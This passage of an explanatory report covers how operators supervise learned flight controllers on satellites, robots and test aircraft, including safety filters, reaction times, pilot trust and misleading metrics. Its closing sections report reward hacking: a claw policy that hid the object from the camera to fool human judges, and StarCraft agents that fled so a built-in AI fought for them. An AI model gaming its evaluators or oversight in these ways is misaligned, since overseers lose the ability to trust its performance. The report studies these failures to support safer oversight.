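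InnoCube combined the two approaches, with a simple form of filtering for the wheel commands and a switch for the rotation rate.

Filtering keeps the mission going, but it makes trouble harder to notice. A switch to the fallback appears in the records as a single event, but if a policy steers towards a wall for five minutes while a filter corrects every command, the aircraft may look as though it is flying carefully. Operators can tell the difference if the software records the size of each correction, and a rising average would be a good reason to stop the test.

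Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested filtering with learned controllers in a laboratory in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024). Small drones copied the movements of a 12-kilogram spacecraft as it circled a second spacecraft and inspected 99 points on the second one's surface. The filter had to keep the two at least 10 metres apart, using a stopping-distance rule much like the one above, and to enforce several speed limits. In the tests below, a metre in space was scaled down to about 1.5 cm in the laboratory.

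In six experiments, the controller and filter received the simulated spacecraft's state while a drone followed its path. Repeats of three of these experiments used the drone's measured state instead, which gave the software realistic noise and errors.

With simulated data, the filter worked on one of the learned controllers without any retraining. It often intervened to enforce the speed limits, which the controller had not learned to obey because they were not enforced in training. At the starting distance of about 48 metres, the stopping rule alone would have allowed the spacecraft to approach at 2.4 m/s, but another rule limited its speed to 0.3 m/s. With the filter, the spacecraft circled a little closer than before and used less fuel, but it failed to inspect every point.

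The hardest test used a conventional controller that deliberately steered towards a collision. With simulated data, the filter stopped the simulated spacecraft at 10 metres, but the drone following it strayed inside the boundary. With measured data, both the simulated and the measured positions went inside. The filter still held the spacecraft close to the boundary instead of letting it continue to the centre, so it prevented a complete failure but did not strictly enforce the limit. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a version of the filter that accounts for disturbances.

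The learned controllers also behaved differently with measured data. In the test without the spacecraft filter, the controller's thrust commands became jittery, and after one orbit the drone veered towards the laboratory wall. A second filter, which the laboratory used to protect its drones, turned the drone away. The spacecraft filter could not have kept the drone away from the wall because its model did not include the wall.

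### Safety without a predictable path

The mathematics behind Guardrails applies to almost any controller whose commands Guardrails filters. If the aircraft starts in a recoverable state and behaves as modeled, it stays in recoverable states. The proof doesn't require a forecast of the controller's path, so in principle engineers can assure safety without predicting what the controller will do. The flight tests show how far this holds in practice.

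Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on five flights of the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft, sometimes deliberately trying to break the limits, and the system completed all 14 test points. In one test, Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above that range and then dive below it, but the aircraft stayed within it.

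The simplified model treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind, and assumed that the wings always met the air at zero angle. It also predicted that the load factor would never exceed the limits the filter placed on the command. In flight, with limits of 0.2 and 4 g, the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g. The excess was harmless and far smaller than the pilot had asked for. But if 4 g had been the load at which a part breaks, the part might have broken even though the proof was valid.

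A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for an unpredictable controller, but a neural network can change its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick, as the jittery thrust in the drone laboratory suggests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter around a network trained by reinforcement learning. In a detailed simulation of the X-62A, the researchers prevented violations by tuning the filter's settings. Together the two results are encouraging, but neither is a flight test of a filter around a learned controller.

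Another approach is to give the learned controller only safe options. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues did this in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (April 2026) with a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover. A conventional controller flew the quadcopter, and a network chose how strongly that controller corrected each kind of error. The network could pick only from a list of settings that the researchers had calculated in advance to be stable.

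They tried four ways of choosing from the list, with 40 simulated flights for each:

| How the software chose settings | Unsafe endings | Average changes of setting per flight | Average score | Largest pitch angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's best choice | 0 of 40 | 27 | −1,873 | 18.0° |
| 10% random | 0 of 40 | 206 | −1,914 | 18.0° |
| 30% random | 0 of 40 | 515 | −2,143 | 18.3° |
| Entirely random | 0 of 40 | 987 | −2,353 | 18.8° |

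Each flight had 1,000 time steps, so the random version changed settings at almost every step. It flew less efficiently, as its lower score shows, but its largest pitch angle was less than a degree above the trained network's. Safety came mainly from the list of settings, and the network's skill affected how well the quadcopter flew.

The result has three limitations. The quadcopter followed a reference trajectory in every flight, so an observer could have predicted its path fairly well even when the settings were chosen at random. Forty flights without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Finally, the proof considers each setting separately. Rapid switching between individually stable controllers can make a system unstable, so a stronger proof would have to cover the switching too.

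All of these methods replace assumptions about the learned controller with assumptions about the rest of the system. The state estimate has to be good enough, which it may not have been when Astrobee failed to dock. The vehicle also has to carry out the fallback's commands. InnoCube's wheels were sometimes slow to respond, so a fallback that used them to stop the satellite's rotation could have failed. Turning the wheels off avoided this problem. The limits also have to include every serious hazard, because a filter can't avoid a wall that isn't in its model.

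Engineers can allow for some of these errors by widening the margins. Suppose the free-flying robot's position estimate may be wrong by 10 cm and its fans may be a fifth weaker than expected. If the policy might accelerate towards the wall during the one-second delay, the monitor has to intervene 1.04 metres from the wall instead of 0.6. If the engineers could show that the policy never accelerates towards a nearby wall, 0.8 metres would be enough. The robot can be safe either way, but it needs more empty space when its operators can predict less of what it will do.

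## Supervising the flight in real time

Software has to handle the fastest emergencies, but people still choose the goal, watch the flight, decide whether to try again after an intervention, and work out what happened. How much of this they can do in flight depends on how quickly a fault develops and how soon they learn of it.

| Task | When | Can a person keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the goal, the limits and the version of the policy | Before the manoeuvre | Yes |
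| Judge each command | During | No |
| Watch the trend | During | Yes, while the link works |
| Stop a fault that takes minutes to become dangerous | During | Yes, while the link works |
| Stop a fault that takes two or three seconds | During | Not from the ground |
| Decide whether to try again | After an intervention | Yes, if the vehicle is stable |
| Reconstruct what happened | After the flight | Yes, if the vehicle recorded enough |

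### Before the manoeuvre

An operator can approve the right target and still start the wrong maneuver if the satellite is using the wrong network or safety limits. InnoCube can store several network files. By radio, operators choose which one to use and can also change the safety limits. Both the network and the limits changed between the October flight and the December experiments, so anyone sending a target in December had to be sure that the satellite had the right versions. If they had loaded the October network by mistake, the satellite would have accepted the target as usual, but that network had not been trained to stay below 20 degrees per second.

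The starting orientation also needed checking. The experiments tested only how well the satellite turned, so it did not need an accurate measurement of where it was pointing. For most turns, the operators entered a chosen value as its current orientation and commanded the same target each time. For a 120-degree turn, they entered a value 120 degrees from the target.

If someone had mistyped that value, the satellite would have made the wrong turn, and its telemetry would still have shown that it had arrived, because every later reading is calculated from the starting value. A colleague could catch the error before the flight by reading the list of commands, or by simulating the list and checking the size of each turn. Either check takes minutes, so an operator would not have time for it during the flight.

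### How long InnoCube's operators would have

If a fault makes the policy command full torque from the Z wheel while InnoCube is turning about its Z-axis at 10 degrees per second, the soft maximum in training, the wheel will accelerate at its limit of 100 rpm per second. Based on figures from Djebko and colleagues, this could raise the satellite's rotation rate by about 3.5 degrees per second each second. The satellite would then reach the hard limit of 20 degrees per second after 2.9 seconds.

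The recorded telemetry has one reading every two seconds, so an operator might wait that long for the first sign of trouble. The radio signal itself takes almost no time. Even when the satellite is on the horizon, about 2,600 km away, the signal arrives in 9 milliseconds. The ground station, the network and the display software add more. If they take half a second in each direction, and the operator needs two seconds to notice the change, decide and press a button, then

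response time = 2 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 5 seconds

The telemetry interval in this sum comes from the experiment, but the other figures are assumptions, and two seconds is quick for a person who has been watching uneventful numbers for ten minutes. In five seconds the satellite's rotation rate could rise by 17 degrees per second, to 27 degrees per second, unless the wheel reached its own speed limit first. Even if a reading arrived at the moment the fault began, the remaining three seconds would be slightly too long.

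The operator could act earlier by using a lower threshold. With a five-second response, they would have to act at 2.7 degrees per second to stop the satellite by the time it reaches 20. But that threshold would have ruled out the 13 December manoeuvre, which went well even though the satellite was already turning at 6.16 degrees per second when the policy took over.

Other faults leave more time:

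| Fault | Time from 10 to 20 degrees per second | Time left after a five-second response |
|---|---|---|
| Z wheel at full torque | 2.9 s | None |
| X or Y wheel at full torque | About 12.5 s | About 7.5 s |
| Electromagnet pushing the wrong way about Z | About 2 minutes | Nearly 2 minutes |

Live supervision of InnoCube could therefore stop most of these faults if the operator was attentive and the link was working, but it could not protect against the Z wheel.

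Engineers can also give the operator more time to react by limiting how quickly the vehicle can accelerate. On the first flight the torque cap was 50 rpm per second, half the later value. With that cap, the Z wheel would have needed 5.8 seconds to take the satellite from 10 to 20 degrees per second, so a five-second response would have been just fast enough. Djebko and colleagues don't say that they chose the cap with an operator's reactions in mind, but the extra time is another reason to set tight limits on a first flight.

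The onboard monitor also takes time to react. If it checks once a second, like the rest of InnoCube's control software, the rotation rate could exceed the limit by 3.5 degrees per second before the monitor acts. With an operator who takes five seconds to respond, the overshoot could be five times as large.

### What an operator can see during a pass

InnoCube circles the Earth about every 95 minutes, and the longest passes over the ground station last about 12 minutes. Operators can therefore watch it for at most an eighth of an orbit, and on many orbits it never comes within range.

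The policy's first flight took place within a pass that began at about 10:40 UTC on 30 October. The satellite started turning at 10:43:24 and had settled by 10:45:18, which left the team roughly four minutes to see whether it held its orientation. At one reading every two seconds, the 114-second turn produced 57 readings.

Those readings included the satellite's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that describe a rotation. The team always set the target to (1, 0, 0, 0) so that people could judge progress at a glance on the mission's dashboard. If the satellite is an angle θ from its target, the first number is cos(θ/2), ignoring its sign, and the other three form a vector of length sin(θ/2).

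| Angle from target | First number | Combined length of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 120° | 0.500 | 0.866 |
| 30° | 0.966 | 0.259 |
| 10° | 0.996 | 0.087 |
| 1° | 0.99996 | 0.009 |

The first number is easy to watch but nearly useless at the end of a turn. At 10 degrees from the target it is already 0.996, which a display rounded to two decimal places would show as 1.00. An operator who wants to know whether the satellite has settled should watch the other three numbers, which are still falling at that point. A single angle in degrees would be better still, especially for anyone who doesn't work with quaternions every day.

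The short passes also limited what the team could test. The team had planned for the satellite to slow its reaction wheels with its electromagnets, which takes more than 2,000 seconds, or nearly three of the longest passes. At first the satellite could not run a list of commands while out of contact with the ground, so the team tested the wheel control alone.

### Flights that nobody watched

Once InnoCube could run command lists, the operators approved several turns at once. One upload on 17 December covered seven turns, spaced 120 seconds apart, and nobody on the ground had to approve the second turn after seeing the first.

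A list like this runs on a fixed schedule. When InnoCube's hand-designed controller flew the seven turns on 15 December, it failed to settle within one degree on either of the first two, and the third began anyway. This did no harm, and the team wanted data from every turn. But if a failing wheel had caused the first miss, a live operator could have paused to look into it, while the list would have kept running for another 12 minutes. Engineers could automate the part of the operator's job that is easiest to write down by adding a condition to the list, such as "start the next turn only if this one has settled".

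Engineers have to decide in advance whether a vehicle should stop when its supervisor can no longer see it. When the Astrobee robot lost its link to the ground during its second docking attempt, it carried on and docked, protected by its automatic recovery. Stopping might not have been safer, because to hold still Astrobee would have relied on the position estimate that may have spoiled the first attempt. For InnoCube, requiring a constant link would have ruled out the 15-minute experiments, since no pass lasts that long.

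Even with a link, how much an operator can influence Astrobee depends on how fast the robot is flying. If it covers half a metre in 30 seconds, it moves about 8 cm in the five seconds an operator takes to respond, so the operator can stop it soon enough to be useful. At the software's speed cutoff of 50 cm per second, it would travel 2.5 metres before it began to brake. A speed limit well below the cutoff would therefore help a remote supervisor more than a better screen would.

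### Trying again after an intervention

After a fallback, a person decides what to do next. No one had to make that decision on InnoCube, but Astrobee's operators had to decide, partway through a short session, whether to let the policy try to dock again.

They could see that the robot was stable under its standard controller. They could not have been sure why the attempt had failed, because Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause even from the recorded data. A second attempt was likely to work if the cause was a temporary error in the position estimate, but it might have failed in the same way if the policy was at fault.

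Trying again was still reasonable. The onboard check had just caught a failure and the recovery had worked, so the operators had good reason to expect that another failure would also be harmless. The robot also first returned to its position in front of the dock, which gave it room to start again. A third attempt after two identical failures would have been harder to justify, because a temporary error would have been a less likely cause.

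When something goes wrong with a vehicle that cannot hold still, the supervisor has to take control before looking for the cause. This is one reason test aircraft carry pilots.

### Pilots aboard test aircraft

A pilot in the cockpit can see the horizon and other aircraft, feel a turn tighten and hear the engine without waiting for telemetry. The controls are within reach, so the only delay in an intervention is the pilot's own. In cloud or darkness the inner ear can mislead a pilot about which way is up, and instruments are more reliable. But a remote operator looking at four numbers every two seconds has no comparable cues.

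The most demanding test of this arrangement so far was the series of dogfights between the X-62A and a crewed F-16 in 2023. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, safety pilots could disengage the AI without relying on it. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

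Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied AI agents, lists the conditions for calling off an engagement in *Autonomy for the World*. They included coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft or descending below 10,000 feet. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, they would go from 2,000 feet apart to 1,000 feet in about 0.6 seconds. A pilot who waited until they broke the separation limit would be too late to do anything about it.

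The pilots therefore had to judge much earlier whether the two aircraft would miss. An aircraft that stays at the same point on the canopy while growing larger is on a collision course, and one that slides steadily to the side will miss. Pilots can use this cue without knowing the AI's plans, as long as neither aircraft turns sharply at the last moment. The supervisor of a learned controller needs to be able to rule out such a turn, or to keep far enough away that it wouldn't cause a collision.

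Pilots learn what the AI is likely to do by watching it fly, and starting with easier manoeuvres gave them some of that experience. But Aerospace America reports that engineers often rewrote software overnight and uploaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already airborne, and that they switched between versions of the agents during flights. The expectations a pilot forms while watching one version may not fit the next.

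The absence of interventions is encouraging evidence about the agents and the preparation, but much weaker evidence that the pilots are an effective safeguard, because no flight required them to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre and recover from it in time. Engineers could test whether they can by having the software make a deliberate mistake at a safe height and distance, without telling the pilot when to expect it.

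Confirming the goal has also become harder. DefenseScoop reports that the X-62A flew 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in April 2026, using live data from an infrared sensor. In the earlier dogfights, a human locked onto the target while the AI flew, but in the new tests the AI did both, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. An operator who has sent Astrobee to a position knows where it is going, but a pilot whose aircraft picks its own target has to find out what it picked before judging whether a turn is good.

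The US Air Force has since moved from this one special aircraft to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) describes F-16s with a conversion kit that connects AI agents to the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The switch's simplicity is an advantage in an emergency, but only if the pilot recognises the emergency. DARPA does not describe automatic limits like the X-62A's, so it is hard to compare how much each aircraft depends on its pilot's attention.

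The pilot had a different job in Sweden's three Gripen E flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, when an AI agent called Centaur manoeuvred the fighter in simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire imaginary weapons. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) quotes Saab, the manufacturer, as saying that the pilot remains the commander of the aircraft. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that Saab had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Neither account explains how the pilot overrides the AI.

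Long range gives the pilot more time to consider the other aircraft. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two fighters 50 km apart take more than 90 seconds to meet. But the pilot can't see an opponent at that distance, so has to judge the AI's manoeuvres from the same sensors and displays the AI uses, and can't catch a sensor error by looking out of the window.

DARPA and Saab both expect people to supervise aircraft they are not sitting in. DARPA wants pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, and Saab says its agents could fly uncrewed aircraft alongside a piloted one. A pilot supervising uncrewed aircraft this way will feel the motion of their own aircraft but not of the others, so they will be in much the same position as an operator on the ground when supervising the others.

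### Measuring whether pilots trust the AI

A safety pilot has little to do except watch. In service, the AI's purpose would be to free the pilot for other work. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which ran the X-62A dogfights, therefore wanted to know whether pilots would trust an AI to fly while they managed a wider battle.

The University of Iowa tested this in the L-29, a small two-seat jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat flew the aircraft by following commands from an AI, so it seemed to the test pilot in the back that the AI was flying. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* says the researchers recorded where the test pilot's head and eyes pointed. They also measured the average time between disengagements, much as developers of self-driving cars count the miles between them.

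This setup provided realistic forces and a realistic view without letting new software control a jet. But a human pilot may smooth out abrupt commands and would presumably refuse a dangerous one, so the person in the back seat may have been judging an AI that seemed to behave slightly better than it would if it flew the jet itself.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) studied nine pilots across nine dogfight scenarios in live flight. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring the AI. As possible signs of trust, the researchers measured how often the pilots disengaged the AI, how much they checked on it and their mental workload, and compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings.

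Researchers could measure a pilot's trust in the AI in real time, but they could not yet tell whether the pilot trusted it too much, too little or about the right amount. Suppose two pilots each disengage an AI three times in an hour. One prevents three accidents and the other interrupts three harmless turns, but both average 20 minutes per disengagement. To tell the two pilots apart, researchers also need to know what the AI would have done next, which they can estimate by simulating the rest of the manoeuvre.

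Eye tracking has a more direct use, because a pilot can't respond to something they haven't looked at. Suppose a pilot checks the aircraft's flight for one second in every ten and spends the rest on the mission. A fault that takes three seconds to become dangerous will start and become dangerous between two checks 60% of the time. If the fault takes nine seconds or more, the pilot will always look before it becomes dangerous, though perhaps only just before. Checking more often helps, but it leaves the pilot less attention for the mission, and freeing that attention was the reason for using the AI.

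*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system designed to help pilots divide their attention. This study too used live combat manoeuvres in which an AI only appeared to be in control, and it tracked the pilots' eye and head movements. With the system, pilots did better at their tasks overall, trusted the AI more and had a lower mental workload.

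Better performance with less effort is a useful result, particularly from real flight. The increase in trust is harder to interpret, because the pilots may have been too suspicious of a good controller before, or may have become dangerously less likely to question a bad one. Researchers could distinguish these by introducing occasional faults and comparing how many the pilots caught with and without the system.

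The programme made most of these measurements outside the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes numerous trust flights in the L-29, followed by simulator tests in January 2023 and plans for flights in the X-62A later that year. The pilots in the L-29 studies were judging an AI they could not fully see at work, and the safety pilots in the X-62A had no battle to manage. The more demanding case, in which a busy pilot supervises a learned controller that is actually flying the aircraft, needs separate evidence.

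### Showing the operator how confident to be

The information on a display can affect whether operators rely on a system too much or too little. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) cites a 2006 study in which people did better when a display showed how a system's confidence was changing than when it showed only the system's overall reliability.

InnoCube shows why this might be. By the end of December, an operator could have been told that the retrained policy had settled in all 15 reported manoeuvres. That is accurate and encouraging, but it would not have helped the operator decide what to do on 8 December, when the X wheel stopped responding. A message that the wheel had not responded to its last four commands would have been more useful, because it concerned the manoeuvre in progress.

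An operator can use the controller's overall reliability to decide whether to start a manoeuvre, and its current confidence to decide whether to let it continue. A system that assesses its own competence could supply both, provided it updates its estimate fast enough.

A confidence display can also mislead. If the software calculates its confidence from the same faulty position estimate the controller uses, it may report high confidence while the robot heads for the wrong place. The wheel message avoids this problem because it compares the software's command with a sensor measurement. Operators should know which of these two kinds of evidence a display uses.

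### What existing aviation rules require

Airliner pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, and US and European certification rules cover this in detail. Each pilot must have a control that quickly disconnects the autopilot. Disconnecting it must not normally cause more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. The cockpit must also show the autopilot's current mode and any mode armed to take over later.

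A pilot who sees that the autopilot will level off at 10,000 feet knows the target altitude but not the exact curve the aircraft will fly. For small drones, the ordinary US rules require the remote pilot to be able to see the aircraft well enough to know its location, attitude, altitude and direction of flight. These requirements concern the aircraft's present state, its current aim and the means of taking over, and do not include a second-by-second path in advance.

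A learned controller could in principle meet the existing requirements, but they were not written with one in mind. Pilots can infer a lot from an autopilot's mode because engineers designed each mode to behave in a particular way, and pilots train with it. If the display shows only "learned controller on", the pilot knows the mode's name but not what behavior to expect. Airliners also normally fly a route that air traffic controllers know beforehand and use to keep aircraft apart. A learned controller on such a flight would have to stay close to its route, even if nobody could predict each small correction.

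### Reconstructing the flight

InnoCube's policy issued a command every second, but the published telemetry has a reading only every two seconds, so half of the policy's commands are missing. This gap matters more than it would for the hand-designed controller because the policy's inputs include measurements from the previous second and its own previous command. An engineer who wants to feed the original inputs back into the network has to estimate the missing values.

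A complete record would not be large. The policy has 39 inputs and three outputs. At four bytes for each number, a 15-minute experiment produces

42 × 4 × 900 = 151,200 bytes

or about 151 kilobytes. The network file that the team sent up to the satellite was about 105 kilobytes. The satellite could store the full record during an unsupervised run and send it down over later passes.

The satellite did not necessarily carry out commands at the moments when telemetry readings were taken, so Djebko and colleagues counted each manoeuvre from the reading just before the first visible wheel command. This avoided making the manoeuvres look shorter than they were. Because the readings were two seconds apart, the settling times are uncertain by about two seconds, which is unimportant for a 96-second turn but would matter in analysing a three-second runaway.

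Although Astrobee's policy ran 62.5 times a second, its network is small enough that recording all its inputs and outputs for seven minutes would take only about 2 megabytes. An engineer could use that record to check whether the policy responded to its inputs during the failed docking as it did in simulation, but not whether the inputs were right. If the robot's position estimate had drifted, the record would contain the drifted positions, and finding the error would require something independent of the estimate, such as video from a fixed camera showing both the dock and the robot.

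## Where good performance metrics mislead

An operator who cannot check a route in advance depends on what the vehicle measures during the flight. Those measurements can all look good while the vehicle is pointing the wrong way or overheating its motors.

### When the controller and the monitor share a sensor

A slow error in a position estimate is harder to catch than a sudden one. Suppose Astrobee is holding still, its monitor has a limit of 25 cm on position error, and the estimate jumps by 30 cm. The reported error passes the limit at once and the monitor intervenes. If the estimate instead drifts by 1 cm per second for 30 seconds, the policy corrects each small error as it appears. The reported error stays near zero while the robot moves 30 cm from where it should be. The relationship is

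reported error = true error + estimation error

and a good controller keeps the reported error close to zero. The true error then becomes as large as the estimation error, in the opposite direction.

On Astrobee's first docking attempt, the reported error crossed its threshold. This could have come from the localisation fault that Chapin and colleagues suspect, if it developed quickly, or from a policy that steered badly despite an accurate localisation estimate. For most of the other manoeuvres, the evidence that the robot reached its goal comes mainly from that estimate, with video as a rough check. Docking gives stronger evidence because the dock can correct a misalignment of no more than about 1 cm. The second attempt succeeded, so the estimate was probably accurate by then.

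In these experiments, InnoCube estimated its orientation from its gyroscopes alone and had no dock or similar reference to check the estimate against. The satellite carries sun sensors, but the team did not use them because combining them with the magnetometer did not yet give accurate, continuous results. Djebko and colleagues point out that this suited a test of control, since errors in the other sensors could not affect the measured orientation. But "within one degree of the target" is therefore a gyroscope measurement, and it does not account for errors in the gyroscopes themselves.

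The team estimated the gyroscopes' errors by finding the values that best fitted the satellite's equations of motion and its magnetic measurements. The raw Y-axis reading was off by 0.76 degrees per second. Uncorrected, that error would make the calculated orientation wrong by 91 degrees after two minutes. The policy could still have brought the reported error close to zero, and the telemetry would have shown a successful turn.

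Smaller errors probably remained after the correction. For training, Djebko and colleagues assumed a typical constant error of 0.098 degrees per second about the Z-axis, which adds up to nearly 12 degrees in two minutes. They made this figure deliberately pessimistic by covering the satellite's whole temperature range and then adding 20%. They call their accuracy results conservative because the telemetry includes sensor errors. That is fair for random noise, which makes a steady satellite look unsteady, but a constant error turns the satellite away from its target while the reported orientation still looks correct.

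A crude independent sensor would have helped. A sun sensor accurate to 10 degrees could expose a 91-degree error, though it could not confirm one-degree pointing. The most demanding task in InnoCube's original mission needs pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees. A second gyroscope of the same model would be less useful, because it might drift with temperature in the same way as the first.

Two different sensors can also check each other when physics links what they measure. For example, the Z wheel's measured speed falsely jumped by about 185 rpm, but a real jump of that size would have changed the satellite's rotation rate by about 6.4 degrees per second. Software could compare wheel speed with rotation rate during a flight, which would protect the policy as well as the monitor, since wheel speed is one of the policy's inputs.

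A simpler check would use the torque cap, which limits a wheel's change in speed to 100 rpm per second. It would reject a jump of 185 rpm between readings one second apart, but the telemetry that operators see has readings two seconds apart, so the same jump would pass.

### Measuring only what repeats

Djebko and colleagues calculated pointing accuracy only for the periods after the satellite had settled. They considered the turns hard to compare because they could fly only a few, and unmodelled disturbances, faulty wheels and uncertain timing affected each one differently. Most of these differences matter much less once the satellite settles, so the team could compare pointing accuracy in orbit and in simulation.

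The reason is good, but the choice leaves out most of the flight time. On 17 December the seven settled periods made up 376 of the 836 seconds. For the other 55%, the satellite was still turning or settling, which is when it is most likely to approach its rotation limit. The team published the length of each turn, along with graphs and the raw telemetry, but no statistics for peak rotation rate, overshoot or wheel effort. An operator needs those figures even if they vary, because a peak of 19 degrees per second is a warning whether or not the next turn repeats it.

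Even the peak rotation rate recorded in the telemetry may be lower than the true peak. At full torque, the rotation rate about Z can rise by 3.5 degrees per second in one second and fall by the same amount in the next, so a peak of that size could occur between two readings and go unrecorded.

The definition of settling also guarantees part of the result. A settled period must begin with 15 seconds within one degree, and those 15 seconds made up more than half of the shortest of the seven periods. Keeping the policy's reported error to 0.91 degrees or less throughout all seven was still an achievement, because the hand-designed controller met the same definition on one turn and later strayed to 2.6 degrees.

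The policy was trained to a target of one degree, while the hand-designed controller had a much looser requirement. The policy was more accurate, and the hand-designed controller moved the satellite more smoothly. Djebko and colleagues seem right to present the comparison as context rather than to decide which controller is better.

Stewart and colleagues also measured selectively when they tested how well each controller coped with a lighter robot. They calculated how much the robot's position over time along the direction of travel changed with its mass, but left out sideways drift and rotation, where the policy differed most from the standard controller. Their success rate of about 92% in simulation doesn't show how badly the remaining robots failed. A robot that stopped 11 cm from the goal lowers the rate as much as one that flew off at speed.

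### Harm that no limit covers

A vehicle can stay within every limit and still damage something that nobody thought to measure. In early simulations for DARPA's dogfighting programme, AI agents consistently beat human pilots. But those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Some of the winning manoeuvres might have broken a real jet. The team added structural rules before the live flights.

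Such gaps matter more in reinforcement learning because training favours whatever earns the most reward. Reward exploitation, often called reward hacking, happens when a policy scores well in a way its designers did not want. The InnoCube team penalised abrupt changes in the wheel commands to guard against one form of it, "bang-bang" control, in which a wheel switches between full torque in opposite directions.

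Djebko and colleagues don't explain how this would help, but a policy could alternate full commands that cancel out to keep a satellite turning at just under the soft maximum of 10 degrees per second, so that it arrives sooner. About the X-axis, each command would change the rotation rate by only 0.8 degrees per second. Rotation rate, wheel speed and torque could all stay within their limits while the torque reversed every second, wasting power and perhaps wearing out the wheels.

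The penalty that the team subtracted from the reward was

50 × ‖a(t) − a(t−1)‖²

Here a(t) is the list of three wheel commands at step t, each between −1 and 1. Switching one wheel from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other changes its command by 2 and loses the policy 200 points, while a change of 0.1 loses it half a point. The policy can earn at most 21 points in a step, so constant reversals would lose far more than they gained. Djebko and colleagues don't report that any policy had behaved this way.

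Abrupt commands caused trouble on a real drone. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) tested Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller, against a conventional one on a small quadrotor. The controllers had to match the rotation rates a pilot requested. The third row shows the average for ten policies the team trained with its own method, CAPS.

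| Controller | Average tracking error | Average current | Roughness of motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A | 4.3 |
| CAPS | 9.28°/s | 4.86 A | 0.16 |

Neuroflight's tracking error, the difference between the requested and actual rotation rates, was almost as low as the conventional controller's in flight and had been lower in simulation. But Neuroflight drew nearly three times as much current because its motor commands oscillated rapidly, which could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. An operator watching only the tracking error would have missed this problem.

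Neuroflight's designers had rewarded smooth control, so it is not purely a case of reward exploitation. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the policy fitted its complicated reward and simulator too closely, and that its smoothness did not carry over to the real drone. To separate these causes, they also trained policies on a one-dimensional task with no noise or complicated physics, in which the ideal command equaled the error. The policies still tended to learn nearly on-off commands that reached the target quickly and then oscillated around it.

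CAPS puts smoothness directly into the training objective:

J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Mysore and colleagues added two weighted penalties to the usual training objective. One grows when successive commands differ, and the other grows when the current state and a slightly altered copy of it lead to different commands. The drone then used about 79% less current than with Neuroflight, but its tracking error nearly doubled. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. A team that judged controllers by tracking alone would have chosen Neuroflight, even though it overheats.

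Smoothing the commands after training is less reliable. In the one-dimensional task, one type of filter caused a complete loss of control because the network had never trained with it.

A penalty may also solve only the problem it was added to fix. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023), agents trained with both smoothness penalties still occasionally used excessive thrust to reduce their errors quickly. The researchers added a third penalty for commands far from a normal value, such as the thrust needed to hover. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) uses all three types of penalty and still describes oscillating motor commands as a major challenge.

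### When the measurement becomes the target

A policy can learn to exploit errors made by the people who judge its performance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment in which people watched video of a robotic claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. Their judgements were used to train the policy. Because they saw the claw from only one angle, the policy learned to place it between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. An operator watching a docking through a single camera could make the same mistake, but a policy would learn to cause it only if the operator's judgements affected its training.

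Another of their cases is directly relevant to fallbacks. Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer happened.

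A learned flight controller could develop the same habit if engineers trained it with a capable fallback and rewarded it for reaching the goal whether it or the fallback was flying. Crossing a limit would then be an easy way to dock, because the fallback would take over and finish the maneuver. Nothing suggests this happened in either space experiment. Astrobee's fallback only held the robot still, and InnoCube's switched the controller off. But a team that trains with a fallback should not reward the policy for anything the fallback achieves.

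Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and they recommend distrusting a new one even after extensive testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns its reward by hovering near the people it serves while its battery runs dangerously low, and advises engineers to record real task measurements separately from the reward. For a flight controller, these measurements should include power use and motor temperature, and preferably someone who did not write the reward should choose them.

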